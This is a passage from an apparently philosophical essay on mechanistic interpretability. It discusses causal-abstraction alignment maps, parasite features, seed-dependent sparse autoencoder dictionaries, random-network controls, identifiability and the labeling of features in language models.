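The activations in one layer of a network that solves the task can be re-described with two numbers, the first serving as the block for "first pair matches" and the second as a spare. The four inputs produce four different activation states, so an alignment map can send them to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either number alone then identifies the input. A lookup table can read "first pair matches" off the first number, with 1 or 2 meaning yes and 3 or 4 meaning no.

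An interchange intervention mixes two states. With input 1 as the base and input 3 as the source, the swap gives (3, 1). No input produces this state in the network, so nothing yet determines which activations φ<sup>−1</sup> should map it to. The algorithm combines the differing first pair of input 3 with the matching second pair of input 1 and answers "no". The builder of the map therefore picks an unused activation state on which the network answers "no" and has φ<sup>−1</sup> send (3, 1) there. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of the two numbers, four come from real inputs, and the builder assigns the other twelve in the same way.

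The builder can match the same network to another algorithm by changing only the assignments. Suppose the first number is now the block for "second pair matches". The combination (3, 1) then joins the matching second pair of input 3 to the matching first pair of input 1, so the right answer is "yes", and φ<sup>−1</sup> must send (3, 1) to a "yes" state. Eight of the twelve assignments change, and the network stays the same.

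The general proof works layer by layer. Because the states that occur are countable and the network loses no information, each state can be given a different real number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then contains a complete record of the input and of any earlier swaps, and the spare coordinates preserve this record for later layers. For the mixed states, the proof relies on every answer being reachable. If one activation state leads firmly to a given answer, so does a small region around it, because networks are continuous functions. That region contains infinitely many states, enough to give each mixed state its own. A final step extends the map to the rest of activation space.

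The network has to succeed at the task because trials without a swap must also give the right answer. In those trials, φ and φ<sup>−1</sup> cancel and the network gives its original answer, so no alignment map can correct a wrong one.

The proof shows why perfect agreement can be uninformative. The alignment map has the algorithm's answers built into it, and the network supplies the "yes" and "no" states that the map points to.

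### Maps that training finds

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training can find one. They compared identity maps, which leave the units unchanged; linear maps, which rotate or reflect activation space; and non-linear maps, which are invertible neural networks.

The first experiments used the pairs task and small networks with three layers of 16 units, which learned to answer more than 99% of inputs correctly. With linear maps, the match to the two-variable algorithm was good in the early layers and much worse in the last one, which might suggest that the variables are located early in the network. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex non-linear map also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights (in the best of five runs).

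The experiments failed to match one algorithm to the network, although the theorem covers it. This algorithm copies the first of the four items into a variable, then computes the answer in a single step from that copy and the other three items. Accuracy stayed near 50% for all three kinds of map, the level of guessing on a yes-or-no task. When the non-linear map was trained on 1,280,000 examples, it did not get above 55% even on those examples. When it was trained on only 1,000, it got above 99% on them. The likely explanation is that a map of this size can memorise a thousand swaps but is too small to represent the very complicated function that the proof describes.

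The second set of experiments used the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or the person named second. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, with random weights. The largest model learned the task around training step 3,000, while an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect accuracy at every step. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

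These results go beyond the theorem, which requires the network to succeed at the task. An untrained network can still score high because the trials measure only what happens after a swap. Each swap creates a mixed state, and the map can be trained to send that state wherever the network happens to give the desired answer. This means the map, rather than the network, can in effect learn the task.

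In the main language experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. So the perfect match with an untrained model probably depended on the particular names, while the match with the trained model did not.

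The other experiment started from networks whose algorithm was known. The input has three pairs, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other two does. Two algorithms can compute this. "And-or-and" checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then returns "yes" if either check succeeds. "And-or" checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then returns "yes" if both checks succeed. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the variables of "and-or-and" in their second layer and others to store those of "and-or", then looked for both algorithms in each network.

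| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| and-or-and | and-or-and | about 100% | about 100% |
| and-or-and | and-or | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| and-or | and-or | about 100% | about 100% |
| and-or | and-or-and | about 65% | about 100% |

Linear maps recovered the difference that training had created, while non-linear maps erased it. This is good evidence for restricting the maps, but the training method made the result likely because it stored each variable in its own set of units, which a linear map can easily pick out. A network trained without this constraint might store its variables differently.

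Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The Pythia results incline them toward the linear hypothesis, but they admit that they have no argument to support this intuition.

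### One circuit, two descriptions

The rival algorithms can be simple, as in two circuits that Geiger and colleagues compare for the pairs task. The first is the algorithm above, with the variables "first pair matches" and "second pair matches". The second keeps "first pair matches" but replaces "second pair matches" with "both pairs show the same relation", which it computes from all four items in one step and copies to the output. Here are the values for two inputs.

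| Input | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Both pairs show the same relation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle, circle; smile, frown | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| circle, square; smile, frown | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |

"Second pair matches" has the same value in both rows, while "both pairs show the same relation" changes, so the two variables differ. But given "first pair matches", either one determines the other. The second pair matches exactly when "first pair matches" and "both pairs show the same relation" have the same value. These values are 1 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 1 in the second, so the rule gives 0 both times, which is correct. The rule can also be reversed, so it translates one-to-one between the states of the two circuits.

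Both circuits give the same answer to every input, but they react differently to simple interventions. If "first pair matches" is set to 1 on the second input, the first circuit's two variables are then 1 and 0, and its answer changes from "yes" to "no". The second circuit still answers "yes", because its output depends only on the other variable, "both pairs show the same relation". To imitate the first circuit, the second must also be made to compute that variable from the two faces alone. The faces differ, so the variable becomes 0 and the answer becomes "no".

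If such compound operations count as interventions, the second circuit implements the first. Geiger and colleagues accept that, on this reading, "first pair matches" is represented by an operation that one can perform on the second circuit, rather than by a set of states of some variable. This notion of a vehicle is far from what interpretability researchers usually have in mind when they label a direction or a unit.

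Allowing only simple maps would rule out this reading. The possible values of "first pair matches" and "both pairs show the same relation" form the four corners of a square. "Second pair matches" is 1 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 at the other two corners. No straight line separates the 1s from the 0s, so a linear probe could not read "second pair matches" off the second circuit.

### Restricting the translations

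Geiger and colleagues build such restrictions into their definition. A system implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed translations if some translation in the class, followed by a grouping into blocks, turns the system into the algorithm. By the theorem, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm for the task it solves if the class contains every one-to-one function, but far fewer do if it contains only linear functions.

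One could choose the class of allowed translations by appeal to natural properties, or to an independent theory of what the vehicles represent. Geiger and colleagues mention both options but adopt neither. They accept a match under any class of translations as genuine implementation, but hold that a match under a very complex translation explains little.

They accept the permissive notion because it fits their interventionist view of explanation, on which explaining something means knowing how to change it and what would happen if things were different. Any match under translation provides this knowledge, since an investigator can use it to control the network as the algorithm predicts. They suggest that one could read the theorem's proof as a recipe for such control.

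This defence is weak, because the control comes from the map. In the toy case, the builder could steer the network from (3, 1) to "no" only because she already knew a state on which the network answers "no". Anyone who knows such a state can produce that answer without mentioning an algorithm. The recipe lets the builder control the network's answers, but the algorithm does not explain why the network gives them. Geiger and colleagues also stress that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps hard to learn, but this applies mainly to the algorithm that copies the first item. Training found the maps for most of the others without much trouble.

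Geiger and colleagues' positive proposal is more promising. Researchers almost always want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs, after further training, and on tasks that nobody has defined exactly. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by following the two-variable algorithm, and she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to solve the task with shapes and arrows. Geiger and colleagues expect a translation to support such predictions only if it uses vehicles native to the system, which is part of their reason for focusing on linear maps. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and then used those variables to predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task.

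The experiment with new names supports the proposal, since the match with the untrained model disappeared when the names changed. But the test does not single out linear maps, because the non-linear map still worked perfectly on the trained model. Success on held-out data is also not enough, because in the experiments with three pairs, non-linear maps matched the wrong algorithm on held-out examples from the same distribution as the training set. The experiments do not settle whether that match would hold under a change of distribution, which is the question that matters most for this reply.

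The two circuits raise a different difficulty, because predictions about new inputs cannot distinguish them. They agree on every combination of inputs, and if both can handle arrows, they will agree on arrows too. Predictions about further training might distinguish them. Suppose someone trains a single linear unit on the circuit's variables to report only whether the second pair matches. The unit can do this with the first circuit by copying an existing variable, but not with the second, because no straight line separates the corners of the square as required. Disabling "first pair matches" also changes the first circuit's answers but not the second's. These facts favour one description without any prior decision that linear maps are special.

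Some evidence supports linear maps. Geiger and colleagues recall that in a network trained on the pairs task, a rotation of activation space alone revealed the two-variable algorithm, which no grouping of the original units had done. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have clearly non-linear representations. Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

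How the class of maps is chosen matters for reference. If the choice depends on an investigator's goals, so does the algorithm that a network counts as running, and so does the content of any feature that gets its content from its role in that algorithm. An interpretationist may accept this. It is awkward for an inflationary theory, on which the relation between a feature and its object should not change when a researcher's interests do. A defender of such a theory can reply that only the interests vary. Whether a given map still works when the names change, or after further training, is a fact about the network whether or not anyone cares about it.

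That reply works as long as the different tests favour the same map. If one map best predicts how a network handles new inputs and another best predicts what it will learn next, the defender has to say which prediction bears on content. The theory of causal abstraction does not settle this. The theorem shows that the existence of a matching map cannot fix what a feature means, though some narrower relation might. Even researchers who use only linear maps find several rival ways to divide a network into features.

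## Rival ways of dividing a network into features

Researchers usually respond to the theorem about unrestricted maps by allowing only simple maps. They look for circuits with few units, single directions in activation space, or dictionaries in which few elements are active at once. Each restriction excludes many candidates but rarely leaves only one. If two ways of dividing the same network pass the same tests but share few features, then anyone who asks what a given feature means has already chosen one division over the other, and the tests do not justify that choice.

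### Searching a small network exhaustively

Nobody can check every candidate in a large network, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses trained networks small enough to search completely. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

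They first looked for circuits by running every subnetwork on its own, with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. Then they interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate by splitting the range of its activations into a part that counts as 0 and a part that counts as 1. They kept only consistent interpretations, in which the value assigned to each unit followed from the values assigned to the units feeding it. A circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

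An even smaller network, with inputs *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. The first layer computes *u* = 2*a* + *b* and *v* = *a* + 2*b*. The next layer computes *p* = *u* + *v* and *q*, the larger of *u* + *v* − 3 and 0. The output is (*p* − 2*q*)/3.

| *a*, *b* | *u* | *v* | *p* | *q* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
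| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Since *u* takes four values, its range can be cut in three places. If only 0 counts as off, *u* is "*a* or *b*". If 0 and 1 count as off, it is "*a*", and if only 3 counts as on, it is "*a* and *b*". The unit *v* has the same options, with "*b*" in place of "*a*". Of the nine combinations, six lose information that the later units depend on. For example, if both units are "*a* or *b*", they don't distinguish one active input from two. In the remaining three, *u* and *v* are respectively "*a*" and "*b*", "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", or "*a* and *b*" and "*a* or *b*". All three are consistent with every run of the network.

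Méloux, Portet and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places that implement it. They tested two of the 56 formulas of suitable depth that compute XOR with "and", "or" and "not". They used interchange interventions, a stricter test because the match must hold when activations are swapped between runs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 mappings in total.

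As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The counts fell when a network had to compute up to four gates at once, as one would expect if some of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s was also ambiguous, with 3,209 perfect circuits in its small final layers alone.

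Méloux, Portet and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

These totals make the threat to meaning look somewhat larger than it is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different units, but a network may compute the same thing twice. Both copies would then have the same content, so they would not threaten meaning. The 536 interpretations per circuit are harder to dismiss, because they assign different variables to the same units.

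### Dictionaries that depend on the seed

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders instead. Their training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the resulting dictionary of features reflected those the network already has, the seed should make little difference.

An early paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that training was robust to the random seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, then trained two autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 32,768 elements, on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order.

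Paulo and Belrose paired the elements of the two dictionaries so that the average similarity within pairs was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted an element as shared if it had a similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner, an angle of about 45 degrees or less, both for the direction that detects the element and for the direction that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activations. By this standard, the two runs shared only 42% of their elements. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 elements trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

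More runs helped only a little. With nine seeds, about 35% of the elements in a dictionary still appeared in no other run, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched with any number of runs. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Longer training increased the overlap, as did an older type of autoencoder with a different sparsity penalty. Some unmatched elements were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. The element paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

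Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less bleak picture. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 elements, and measured how often each element of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. On average, an element reappeared in about 75% of them. Most elements were near one of two extremes. A large group, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and a smaller, unstable group reappeared in at most 5%.

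The unstable elements also had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable elements as stable ones to make up for their lower activity, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's prediction of the next token much less than deleting the stable ones.

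They also found that the unstable elements differ between runs but span similar regions of activation space. Suppose two surveyors map the same field, one with axes pointing north and east, the other with axes pointing north-east and south-east. They can convert each other's coordinates because both sets of axes describe the same field. On this interpretation, changing the seed changes the elements used to describe a region of activation space, but not the region itself.

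This gives some support to the view that there are facts about a network's features, but it has limits. The 75% average comes from GPT-2, a small model, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger ones. The shared region is also large. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the unstable elements use about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so knowing that an element lies in that region is much less informative than knowing its direction. And if the axes really are arbitrary within the region, a single unstable element is no better a candidate for having its own meaning than any other direction there.

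### The size of the dictionary

Even a dictionary that was identical on every run would depend on how many elements the researcher chose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a canonical set of features exists, meaning a unique and complete list of features that have no smaller parts.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" (Leask et al., 2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes, whose elements are features learned from a network's activations. Some elements of a larger dictionary improved a smaller one's reconstructions when moved into it, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others only replaced elements it already had. The paper also trains a second autoencoder on the elements of a large dictionary to break them up. These elements often decomposed into combinations of elements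 like those of a smaller dictionary, so the large dictionary contained compounds.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives an example of why sparsity favours compound features. A small dictionary might contain "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green", so text about a blue square activates two elements. A larger dictionary could instead contain all six combinations of colour and shape, so the same text activates only one. The larger dictionary has six elements instead of five, but the training objective rewards having fewer active at once.

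Sparsity can also distort a single feature. If a dictionary has an element for the name Lily, a more general element for women's names would also be active whenever Lily appears. Training can save an activation by turning the general element into one for women's names other than Lily. Researchers call this feature absorption.

Agreement between seeds cannot settle the choice of dictionary size, because the five-element and six-element dictionaries could each come out the same on every run. The sparsity objective does not measure how well a dictionary matches the model's own computation, which is one possible standard for the right size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues recommend either looking for the units another way or choosing a size that suits the task.

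### Parasite features

Searching a network for algorithms has a similar weakness, even when researchers allow only linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one variable.

Suppose a layer of a language model has two coordinates. The first records the gender of a sentence's subject, −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. The model continues with "are" if the second coordinate is above 0 and with "is" if it is below 0. All the subjects are singular, so the second coordinate is always −1. A researcher proposes the absurd algorithm "if the subject is feminine, use a plural verb" and looks for the algorithm's gender variable along the diagonal between the two coordinates.

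A sentence about a man is at (−3, −1), and a sentence about a woman is at (3, −1). A state's position along the diagonal depends on the sum of its coordinates, which is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. To give the first sentence the second one's position, the intervention moves it along the diagonal by adding 3 to each coordinate, which puts it at (0, 2). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model continues the sentence about the man with "are". The swap makes it seem that gender controls the number of the verb, although nothing in the model connects them.

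Makelov and colleagues described a special case of this in 2023, which they called an interpretability illusion. Their examples involve two directions. One distinguishes the inputs but lies in a part of activation space that later layers ignore. The other would affect the output, but ordinary inputs do not vary along it. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses such directions is not necessarily illusory. They also argued that the explanations were still useful for prediction and control. Méloux, Portet and colleagues think the dispute disappears once both sides say what they want an explanation for.

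In the cases described by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, the model may use the gender direction for other purposes, such as choosing a pronoun, and the verb direction is active whenever a subject is plural. These cases therefore do not rely on ignored or dormant directions. The combination is spurious because the two directions are causally independent, so the first part of Wu and colleagues' reply does not apply. Their appeal to control does apply, but it does not help determine what a direction means. A researcher can control the verb by using the diagonal, even though the model does not use the diagonal to represent gender or number.

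Sutter, Yao and colleagues also proved that such a linear map must exist if some direction separates the inputs by the property in question, some direction steers the output, and the inputs cluster tightly enough. Clustering matters because of the rate at which the map turns differences along the separating direction into shifts along the steering one. In the example, a difference of 6 became a shift of 3, a rate of one half. The rate must be high enough that a swap between a man and a woman pushes the state across the threshold for the verb, but low enough that a swap between two men does not. If men differ little from one another along the separating direction and a lot from women, some rate satisfies both. Under stricter conditions, a pure rotation is enough.

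The first experiment used the man and woman task on Pythia 1B. Each map rotated the activation space, then applied a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In many layers, swaps under these maps strongly shifted the model towards the verb that the absurd algorithm prescribes. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

The second experiment tested a more plausible algorithm. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 because 7 + 4 is more than 9. A published benchmark suggests that a language model may have a variable for carrying. To test this on Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues took the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, and inserted it into 27 + 64, which should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded.

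Further tests suggested that the model does not itself compute this variable. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues plotted the two coordinates, the inputs separated along one diagonal, and the model's answer changed along the other. For subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, the two directions lined up. They then deleted the two-dimensional space from the model's activations, and its accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional spaces left it at about 99.1%. They could also use the same carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10.

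The deletion result is strong but not decisive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. They also have no general definition of causal independence and rely on signs of it, such as the fact that gender and verb number are unrelated in English. A researcher studying a less familiar property may lack such background knowledge and so not notice a parasite.

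### What the controls rule out

Researchers have several ways to guard against mappings that are too easy to find. The oldest is the control task with random labels, on which the part-of-speech probes for BERT also did well. If a probe does much worse on random labels than on the real ones, its flexibility cannot fully explain its success. But the test does not show that the network uses the information, or that training put it there, since even a network with random weights preserves much of the information about its input.

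Random networks provide a control for the first of these gaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They wanted to show that the standard analysis tested so many regions at once that some would appear to respond by chance. The 2025 paper lists similar results in which probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

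They propose a statistical test. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. Then randomise the weights *B* times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and count how many of the random networks score at least as high. The *p*-value, which estimates how often chance would do this well, is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the trained one) / (*B* + 1).

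With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network does as well as the trained one, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

One test compares probes on the language model BERT with probes on random networks. A probe for whether a film review is positive beat guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones in any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The test is hard to pass with so few random networks, so a failure does not prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, and the gap between the trained model and the random ones widened in later layers. Still, a large part of the probes' apparent success came from the architecture and the words themselves.

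Testing on held-out data guards against a different error, fitting the mapping to peculiarities of the examples used to find it. When the theorem's discoverers changed the names in their test sentences, they found that the perfect match with an untrained language model was an error of this kind. Held-out tests do not detect parasites, however, because the diagonal exploits a regularity that also holds for new sentences. For example, a new sentence about a woman still lies on the women's side of the gender direction. The maps of Sutter, Yao and colleagues accordingly passed tests on held-out sentences and sums.

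All of these controls compare a candidate with a case in which there is nothing to find, rather than with a rival that also passes. In the small network above, "*a* or *b*" and "*a*" could both beat random networks as readings of *u*, and two dictionaries from different seeds could both describe real structure in a trained model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call the elimination of dead salmons "a very low bar" and attribute the deeper problem to non-identifiability, the statistical term for cases in which the data cannot single out one answer.

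Their remedy is to specify in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure error. The problem is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the least error. They insist that researchers may choose the questions freely, but that once they have, the best explanation is a fact about the network. This supports the inflationary theorist's reply that only the interests vary, but she still has to say which questions are relevant to content.

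### What mathematicians can prove about units

Researchers also study identifiability mathematically, asking which descriptions of a network's states are equivalent for a given purpose, so that choosing between them is harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied the case in which a concept corresponds to a block of several coordinates instead of one. Under suitable assumptions, several existing methods can recover each block as a whole without determining the coordinates inside it.

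Suppose that a network's states divide into blocks, each block corresponds to one concept, and interventions on the blocks exactly match interventions on the concepts. Zaghw and colleagues proved that only two kinds of re-description, alone or combined, preserve every such correspondence. The first transforms the coordinates inside a block in any way that loses no information. The second reorders the coordinates and updates the pairing of blocks with concepts to match.

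Two units *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1 and each a block of its own, show what goes wrong outside this class. They can be re-described without losing information as *y*<sub>1</sub>, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1, and *y*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub>. In the new description, setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to 0 means setting *y*<sub>1</sub> to whatever value *y*<sub>2</sub> has, so an intervention that fixed one unit now copies another. Reading *x*<sub>1</sub> also requires both *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>. The two circuits for the pairs task are related in much the same way, because "both pairs show the same relation" mixes the variables for the first and second pair. The theorem therefore gives a precise sense in which the circuits divide the computation differently, even though each translates perfectly into the other.

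The guarantee covers all correspondences at once, so a re-description that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular correspondence. Suppose four units form two blocks of two, and each concept depends only on whether the two units in its block differ. Flipping both units of the first block whenever the third unit is on mixes the blocks, but it never changes whether the first two units differ.

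Concept mappings are usually many-to-one, so an intervention that sets a concept may not determine a unique state. If a block stands for "dog" in many of its states, the instruction "make it a dog" does not determine which of them to produce. Zaghw and colleagues chose the state nearest to the current one. The theorem allows any rule for choosing among these states, because they all correspond to the same concept.

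They also trained one reference autoencoder and ten others on artificial data with known true factors. Only the reference and four of the others reconstructed the data well enough to use. In those five, editing one block had the intended effect on the output, and edits transferred from the reference to the others with small errors. The setting was favourable because the architecture matched the process that generated the data.

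This result would fit well with the unstable elements that Gerasimov and colleagues found. If those elements are different axes for the same blocks, then changing the seed leaves each block's meaning intact, and the mistake was to look for meaning in single directions. But the theorem takes the blocks and their concepts as given and does not show how to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues found one large shared region rather than a set of small blocks with a concept each.

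Networks can also be compared without naming their units. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing it. They alter parts of the first network that do not affect its behaviour on the task, which yields a variant with the same algorithm. Then they check whether the variant's activations are more similar to those of the first network or the second. If both networks use the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be equally common over many variants. The score is 1 in that case and falls to 0 when the variants always resemble the first network more.

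The method was tested on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count, and each had 100 implementations. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting and counting networks scored 0.01. So the networks' activations carried information about the algorithm that their answers did not, which counts against the idea that any description is as good as any other. For trained models, however, someone must identify the parts that do not matter, which again raises the question of which circuit is the right one.

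### Grindrod on holism

Some philosophers would say that the search for separate units was misguided from the start. According to holism about meaning, an expression gets its meaning from its relations to many other expressions in the language. Grindrod and others have argued that language models suggest a holistic picture. A model places words in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. A word's position matters only relative to its neighbours, so two different spaces can represent the same meanings if they give words the same neighbours.

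Sparse autoencoders seem to threaten holism, as they suggest that the meaning of a word is a sum of parts. "King" might be a combination of "masculine", "royal" and "leader", and its distance from "queen" would then follow from those parts. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view. It does not strictly contradict holism, since every word might be related to every basic part, but its defenders have usually assumed that most words are unrelated to most parts.

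One argument that features are the parts of what a model's activations mean is that an autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding up features. Grindrod replies by imagining every English word printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet cut into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and one could rebuild many words from the same stock of columns. The columns are parts of the printed sheets, but nobody would think they are parts of the words' meanings.

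He then looks at the features active on "growing" in the sentence from *Moby-Dick* that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". Four features account for nearly all the activity. One responds to forms of "grow", another to the ending "-ing", another to words that come before "me" or "myself", and the last to verbs for things that bodies do. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but the first supplies almost the whole meaning of "growing", and the others look nothing like components of that meaning. Other features he sampled respond to references to salt or to legal citations. A dictionary with tens of millions of features has many more of them than there are words, so it need not be built from a small stock of basic meanings. He concludes that features are meaningful units on the same level as words, and that holists can add them to the network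 of similarities.

One obstacle Grindrod sees is that features are directions in a continuous space, so there is a third between any two, and a network with infinitely many nodes is hard to make sense of. He answers that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning", so the meaningful features can still be countable.

The main difficulty is choosing which directions count as features, rather than how many there are, because a network can have infinitely many nodes. Dictionaries trained with different seeds or of different sizes yield different features. Grindrod declines to rely on the results of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues because they concern only two autoencoders, but the disagreement between seeds raises the same problem.

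He could reply, as he does about words, that two networks of similarities represent the same meanings if they agree about neighbours. That works for words because different models share most of their words. But an element that appears in only one dictionary has no counterpart in the others whose neighbours could be compared with its own. If a feature's meaning consists in its relations to other features, replacing a third of the dictionary could also change the meanings of the elements that stay.

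Holism also leaves open how the whole network of similarities connects to anything outside the model. The network would rule out more permuted labels than the three features "dog", "cat" and "animal" did, but it would still contain only relations between units.

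## Rival labels for one feature, and the case of "truth"

Relations among features do not connect any of them to the world, so researchers make that connection by labeling the features. Even when everyone agrees on the feature, say one direction in one layer of one model, the usual tests often do little to settle which human concept should be its label, because they give rival labels nearly the same score.

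### Writing and scoring a label

People used to write most labels, but language models now write most of them. The standard procedure comes from Bills and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes it, they ran a dataset through GPT-2 and collected the texts that most activated each unit. GPT-4 read these texts and wrote a description of the unit. It then predicted the unit's activations from the description alone, and the correlation between the predicted and actual activations was the description's score.

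This test, called simulation, is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, introduced a cheaper test called detection, in which a model reads the description and decides which of several passages activate the feature. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection and using open models together cut the cost about 150-fold.

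Researchers can also score a label by the feature's effects. They amplify the feature while the model continues a random text (steering), or they remove the feature, and an evaluator judges whether the label fits the resulting change. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) combines this with two tests on inputs. In one, a model writes new examples from the label, and labels that are too broad score poorly because many of the examples fail to activate the feature. In the other, a model checks the label against known activating examples, and labels that are too narrow score poorly.

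Researchers sometimes use scores to choose a feature's label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that the research lab Transluce generated several descriptions for each feature of Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one with the best simulation score. Any bias in the score therefore carries over to the labels.

*FADE* (2025) points out that researchers have not agreed on a single score. The choice matters, as a small example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active on the first three. The table compares four labels on three scores. The last score, overlap, is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

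| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Researchers measure the first score when they show people the inputs that activate a feature most and ask whether a label fits them, which may be the most common way to check a label.

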